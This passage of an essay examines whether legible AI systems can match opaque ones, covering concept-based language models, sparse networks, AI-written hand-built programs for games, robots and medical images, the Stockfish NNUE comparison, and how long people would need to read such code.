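In its 2026 release post, Guide Labs described the performance of *Steerling-8B* as within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. Madsen and colleagues later put its average benchmark performance within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These impressive results don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models used different data and Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. There is no version of the same size without concepts to compare it with.

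Madsen and colleagues trained smaller pairs of models, with and without concepts, over a 1,000-fold range of computation. They conclude that the concepts add a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. But their fitted curves are hard to take literally. For models that predict the next token, the curves imply that with unlimited computation the loss would fall to 1.19 with concepts and 1.86 without, so the models with concepts would eventually perform better.

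More plausibly, Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to an unusual disadvantage in the smallest readable models. The parts that handle concepts take up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of one with 8 billion. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence against a rapidly growing penalty, but they reveal little about its exact size in large models. Steerling-8B had a loss of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

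Its legibility is also limited. Concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. The concepts also come from a large transformer that nobody can read, so a user can learn that "consumer finance" raised the score for "loan" but not why the model detected consumer finance.

### Has anyone removed the trade-off?

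Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in this area. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, they call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design, and report language models that match opaque ones without compromising interpretability.

Their theory starts from three premises about what makes a model interpretable to a person with limited time. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the person. The concepts must determine the output, so that changing anything else leaves it the same. And the model must combine the concepts in a way simple enough for the person to follow.

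A model that obeys all three can lose information, as the theory itself predicts. Barbiero and colleagues' remedy is to add a residual, a second component that can use everything in the text:

prediction score = readable part + residual

They train the readable part as if the residual did not exist, so switching the residual off leaves the same model that training the readable part alone would have produced. They also train the combined model so that changing a concept shifts the combined model's scores about as much as it shifts the readable part's scores.

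The experiments used models with 4 to 10 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Steerling-8B. They were trained on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts. The main test was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A model restricted to concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the opaque model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap. The new design did best among the readable models, but it had 6.0 million parameters, compared with 4.2 million for the opaque model.

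These results support a narrower conclusion than "no compromise". When the residual is on, two passages with identical concepts can lead to different predictions, which violates the second premise. When it is off, the new design has about the same high perplexity as the model restricted to concepts. The model therefore achieves accuracy and full legibility only in different settings. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also worked on this study, had obtained a similar result with birds by adding unnamed features.

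The design still gives users more control over the output, because changing a concept affected the predictions about twice as much as in a model with an ordinary residual. But the residual may also have a strong influence, even when users can control the named concepts.

Barbiero and colleagues also found that Steerling-8B's predictions depend on about 500 of its named concepts, which they acknowledge is still too many for a person to inspect. This analysis left out the model's unnamed concepts. Keeping only the 16 most active concepts made the model perform worse.

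### What each approach makes readable

| Approach | What people can read | What remains hard to read | Largest model | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Every step of some circuits for simple tasks | Most individual weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Sparse activity (Korznikov and colleagues) | Many individual neurons | Attention | Five layers | 8 times as many neurons per MLP |
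| Sparse inputs to MLPs (Mack and colleagues) | Which features enter each MLP | Attention and the MLPs' calculations | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Named and unnamed concepts (Madsen and colleagues) | How much each named concept adds to a token's score | The network that detects concepts, and the unnamed concepts | 8 billion parameters | Benchmark average within about 10% of models trained with more computation |
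| Named concepts only (Barbiero and colleagues) | How concepts determine the next token | The network that detects concepts | About 5 million parameters | Over 10 times the perplexity |

The two approaches that lose the least capability in large models leave most of the computation unreadable. Steerling-8B adds a readable stage near the end of a network, and the ParityTransformer makes the inputs to some steps readable. Sparse weights are meant to make the whole computation readable, but they lose far more capability and have not fully achieved this. The model restricted to named concepts shows that a strict requirement can greatly reduce capability even when it covers only the last stage.

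The models in the table differ in size, in training text and in how the effect of legibility was measured, so the table is not a controlled comparison. A longer list of concepts would probably help the model restricted to 623 of them, and better software might reduce the compute that sparse weights require. But unless the readable part determines most of a model's behaviour, a small loss in capability is weak evidence that legible models can be nearly as capable as others.

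Developers could avoid the loss by keeping the dense model and using a sparse one to study it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple translators between their internal values at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. They suggest doing this for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. People would have to check that the two models work in the same way, because the explanation would come from the sparse model rather than the dense one being used.

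## Can AI programmers make hand-built systems competitive?

Hand-engineered systems may have lost to learned networks partly because people write code slowly. If that was the main reason, AI programmers could now build readable systems that no human team had time to write. In recent experiments, AI-written programs without neural networks came close to learned systems at video games and standard robot tasks, but they usually did worse on medical images.

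### A proposal and a flower detector

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argued for AI programmers in 2024, calling the approach "constructability". In their plan, a language model would write an AI system as ordinary code. Whenever the system failed, the model would propose a change, and tests and reviewers would check it before it entered the program. Each change would be a few lines that a person could read and reject. For now, small networks would handle narrow steps that nobody can write as code.

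Segerie and Gédéon call their argument armchair reasoning. They accept that people never solved Go or ImageNet with plain code, but point out that people are not especially good or fast at coding. They also estimate how large a humanlike program might be. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would have about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, which they say is the size of Apple's macOS.

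The estimate is generous in one way, because it assumes no sleep. But the figure of ten lines per concept is a guess, and it looks least plausible for recognition. For example, "petal" is a single concept, yet nobody knows a ten-line rule that finds petals in photographs.

The researchers tried the idea on one ImageNet class, which consists mostly of daisies. They used Segment Anything, a large learned network, to cut the photographs into pieces, and sorted the pieces by hand because the AI models they had hoped to use were too unreliable. They trained one small network to recognise petals and another to recognise the disc at a flower's centre, and used both to build a flower-head detector that was right about 85% of the time.

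Half of the test photographs showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%. The full detector, built from parts, scored 76%. A small network trained end to end scored 92%, making a third as many errors.

The trial shows that combining detectors for named parts can work much better than guessing. It does not test the main claim, because no AI wrote the rules for recognising a petal. Trained networks recognised the petals, and people did the sorting. Results for one flower also can't show whether the gap would shrink with more work or grow with 1,000 classes. The end-to-end network was tiny, so the gap to the best networks was probably larger. Only the last stage of the detector is readable, as in the eye-screening system IDx-DR.

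### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform those built on human knowledge. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had hoped to encode human understanding of the game. Statistical speech recognition beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT. Sutton thinks building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper.

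Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson favours computation and search, not deep learning as such. An AI agent that continuously writes, tests and rewrites programs uses plenty of both.

Sutton partly supports this reply. He names search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation, and notes that learning played little part in the 1997 victory. But he warns against building in people's ideas about things like space and objects, because the complexity of the world is endless. The constructability proposal's hierarchy, in which windows, wheels and a body make a car, is this kind of knowledge whether a person or an AI writes it.

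This objection would not apply to an agent that found its own rules by search. But a search that rewards only accuracy will keep any rule that raises the score, including rules nobody can understand. So there is less reason to expect readable results from constructability the more closely it follows Sutton's advice.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) disputed the lesson itself in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that successful networks still depend on human design, such as the convolution in vision networks. Sutton's essay also mentions convolution as something modern networks keep. But convolution only makes a network process every part of a photograph in the same way, which is much less specific than a rule for recognising petals.

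### What happened in Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish is a good test of whether search and readable rules are enough. Its search tries sequences of moves, and its evaluation function scores the positions they lead to. Until 2020, the evaluation function was a formula that experts wrote using chess concepts. The developers tested proposed changes by having versions of the engine play thousands of games against each other.

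Segerie and Gédéon calculate that the rating of the chess engine Stockfish rose from 2,748 to 3,528 between versions 1 and 10, while the program stayed at about 14,000 lines. So a readable system can improve greatly, to far beyond any human player, without growing much.

In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network, called NNUE, that could replace the hand-written evaluation. Its inputs are basic facts such as where the pieces stand. They trained it on millions of positions that a search had already evaluated, so it learned to estimate what a search would find without looking ahead.

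The two versions then played each other, with results in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Elo ratings convert a match result into a difference in strength:

expected share of points = 1/(1 + 10^(−difference/400))

In 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 63%, which corresponds to a lead of 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo. In 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads, the lead was 89.5 ± 2.0 Elo. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the full release that followed rated about 130 points above its predecessor, but that figure includes other improvements.

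The gap later widened. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the neural network by August 2023, when the developers deleted the hand-written code. With that gap, it would score only 19% against the network. As on ImageNet, the gap probably grew partly because of where people put their effort.

Both versions in the first match used the same search, so the match is one of the cleanest measurements of how much playing strength is lost by using a readable component. The result is evidence against the idea that search can make up for hand-written rules. An engine with the network plays much better, even though it typically examines only about half as many positions per second.

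The loss was modest by another measure. The Stockfish project reports that its engine gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021, including the network's own contribution, so the network's initial lead of 93 points was worth about 14 months of progress. The readable version was still superhuman at chess in 2020. Segerie and Gédéon are therefore right that search with readable rules can go very far, but learning added something that years of expert tuning had not. A chess program receives the exact position of every piece, so this result is not evidence about how well hand-built systems could recognise objects in photographs.

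### Translating a program and discovering one

When Segerie and Gédéon wrote, AI software engineers had only just appeared. These systems are now fast enough for the labour that constructability requires. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once, ported the old version's 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner, who works for Claude's developer Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

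But every rule in Bun already existed. Each old file specified what the new one should do, and more than a million automated checks could catch deviations. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the program very well among the conditions for repeating the rewrite's success.

A programmer writing code to recognise horses has no existing program to translate. Labelled photographs can serve as tests, but a failed test shows that the answer was wrong without showing which rule would have been right. A program can also pass every test and still fail on new photographs, whereas a faithful translation behaves like the original everywhere. So although the Bun port is strong evidence that writing code now takes much less effort, it provides hardly any evidence that rules for recognition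 exist to be found.

Some AI systems search for new programs. A language model proposes candidates, an automatic test scores them, and the model builds on the best. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* places FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, in this group. They are best known for results in mathematics and algorithm design, where a computer can score each candidate exactly. Those results don't include a readable replacement for an image classifier, so they don't provide a figure to compare with the gap on ImageNet.

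### Games and robots

Jiayi Weng, who maintains a collection of simulated games for AI research, thinks hand-written rules lost mainly because they took too much work to maintain. A new rule fixes one case and breaks another, until nobody dares to delete anything. But a coding agent can rerun all the old cases after every edit. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), Weng tested this idea by having OpenAI's Codex write game-playing programs without neural networks.

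In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent improved its program step by step:

1. An early version predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. It scored 387, then got stuck because the ball kept repeating a path that hit no bricks.
2. The agent found the loop in a video replay. It added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim after a long spell without points, and the score rose to 507.
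3. A rule for fast, low balls raised the score to 839.
4. The agent relaxed the aiming rule late in the game when the ball was close, and corrected for a slight delay in the paddle. The program then scored 864, the maximum.

This is close to what Segerie and Gédéon had in mind, because each change has a purpose that a person can state and check.

Weng then had agents write programs for 57 Atari games without human help. On his scale, a score of 1 matches the human baseline. After nearly 10 million steps of play, the programs that worked from the screen had a median score of 0.81, compared with about 0.88 and 0.92 for two versions of PPO, a common learning algorithm. The comparison leaves out the computation the coding agent used.

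PPO is also a modest baseline. *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions a learned system that had succeeded in 57 Atari games by 2020. Not every program was a general strategy, either. The best one for the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 manoeuvres. Anyone can read such a list, but it would be of little use if the game began differently.

Programs can beat large language models at simple text games. *AutoHarness* (2026) describes programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for 16 one-player games. They earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Although their average was higher, the programs did better in only three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. GPT-5.2 is also a general model rather than one trained for these games, and two-player games were much harder to write programs for.

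More programming time does not guarantee steady progress. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), AI agents built programs for games ranging from a simple dungeon game to StarCraft II. Replays of more than 5,000 saved versions showed that gains levelled off early. The agents investigated individual problems carefully but seldom checked the final program. Better agents might avoid this, but the speed of writing code was clearly not the obstacle.

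Robots add another difficulty because they must interpret camera images. *SEAR* (2026) compares AI-written robot programs with a learned policy that an AI agent trained within the same development time. On two standard sets of tasks, the two approaches scored within two points of each other. When the researchers moved the camera, the programs' score fell to 9%, compared with 69% for the learned policy.

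The programs failed because they assumed the camera was in a particular place when they converted pixels into positions. A careful reader could have found that assumption and predicted the failure, and a programmer could add a step that measures the camera's position. So legibility should help with the repair, but someone has to notice each such assumption first. The learned policy also depended partly on the programs, because its training examples came from them.

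### Images and science questions

*Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of constructability on images. Four coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, received medical images in which people had outlined organs, blood vessels or tumours. The agents had to write programs to outline the same things in new images. In one setting they could use only classical methods, without neural networks.

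The score, called Dice, measures how well two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area/(area in the program's outline + area in the reference outline)

If the two outlines cover 100 pixels each and share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. The table compares the best program that uses no neural networks with nnU-Net, a standard learned system trained on the same tasks. The last column is the program's distance from a perfect score divided by nnU-Net's distance.

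| Task | Best AI-written program without networks | nnU-Net | Ratio of shortfalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart ultrasound (FeEcho4D) | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.9 |
| Heart ultrasound (CAMUS) | 0.876 | 0.921 | 1.6 |
| Heart vessels in X-rays (CARDIAG) | 0.812 | 0.876 | 1.5 |
| Masses in heart ultrasound (CardioMassTTE) | 0.483 | 0.804 | 2.6 |
| Brain tumours in 3D scans (MSD) | 0.730 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
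| Average of all nine 2D tasks | 0.494 | 0.605 | 1.3 |
| Average of all four 3D tasks | 0.685 | 0.779 | 1.4 |

The agents took only hours to write these programs, and one of the programs beat nnU-Net. On most tasks, though, the programs did substantially worse than nnU-Net, with the largest gap for masses in the heart. The averages slightly overstate the programs' performance because they use the best agent's result on each task.

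Cao and colleagues also let the agents train networks from scratch. Scores rose in all 22 matched comparisons on 2D images, by an average of 0.113, and the best results almost equalled nnU-Net's. The agents had eight hours when they could train networks and four when they couldn't. But the typical build without networks took only 1.8 hours, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the improvement.

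In these comparisons, the same programmer worked on both kinds of system with the same data, a control that the history of ImageNet lacks, so slow human engineering cannot explain the gap. But a shortage of computation can reverse it. On 3D scans, the best programs without networks averaged 0.685 and the agents' own networks averaged 0.664, because the agents had only an ordinary processor, on which training 3D networks is slow.

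A program without neural networks can still be hard to read, since classical methods include large collections of decision trees. As with the Fisher vector pipelines, the gap therefore probably understates how much capability is lost by requiring full legibility.

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) set a stricter condition, requiring a language model to write a small question-answering system by hand, with no fitting to data. Three leading models were free to choose any design, and each wrote a table of plain facts and a fixed procedure for looking them up. When asked which adaptation helps a bird fly, one system answered "hollow bones" because its table contained a sentence saying that hollow bones make birds light. Deleting a fact changed about one of 3,530 answers, so people could trace and correct most mistakes.

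The best table scored 54.4% on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. A small pretrained language model that the researchers trained further on such questions scored 82.1%, so the table made 2.5 times as many errors. The table did beat networks trained only on the exam's 3,358 practice questions, the best of which scored 32.7%. The table's facts came from a large language model that had already learned them from text, so the table is in effect a small, readable extract from a network.

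The approach did much worse with pictures. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, systems written this way classified 21% to 28% correctly from raw pixels. Fixed wavelet filters with a trained linear classifier had reached 72%. Part of that gap must come from the ban on fitting anything to data, but the gap suggests that even the best AI programmers cannot write down what they know about how a horse looks. Weng, who is otherwise enthusiastic about AI-written rules, says he cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network.

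### Could anyone read a million lines?

Suppose an AI programmer wrote a competitive vision system of a million lines, and a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour, for six hours a day and 220 days a year. That reader would need about eight days for the 14,000 lines of the old Stockfish, two and a half years for the million lines, and about 250 years for the 100 million lines that Segerie and Gédéon imagine. Someone who skimmed three times as fast would still need ten months for the million.

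AI programmers also write much faster than people read. Sumner's agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak, so 260 people would have had to read continuously to keep up.

A team of twenty-five people could read a million lines in little more than a month, but each would have read only 4% of the program. Whether they understood the whole would depend on how the parts interact. Weng thinks 500 lines in separate, well-tested modules may be easy to maintain, while 80 lines that all affect one another may cause serious trouble later. Bun's old version had 1,448 files, or about a million pairs that could in principle interact. Good design rules out most of those interactions, so a legibility requirement would have to demand good design as well as readable lines.

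Readable code can still hide faults. The Bun port introduced 19 known faults, mostly in lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

Sumner read a lot of the code himself but did not try to read all of it. He relied mainly on the tests and on other copies of Claude, which saw only the proposed changes and were told to find faults in them. Developers of a hand-built AI system could work the same way, and perhaps add proofs for the most critical parts. But their confidence in the code would then rest partly on reviewers that are themselves unreadable networks.

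The AI programmer would also be an unreadable network. Segerie and Gédéon accept this and propose confining the powerful coding model to the laboratory and releasing only the audited code. They acknowledge that this arrangement would be unstable, because the laboratory would be tempted to use the model directly.
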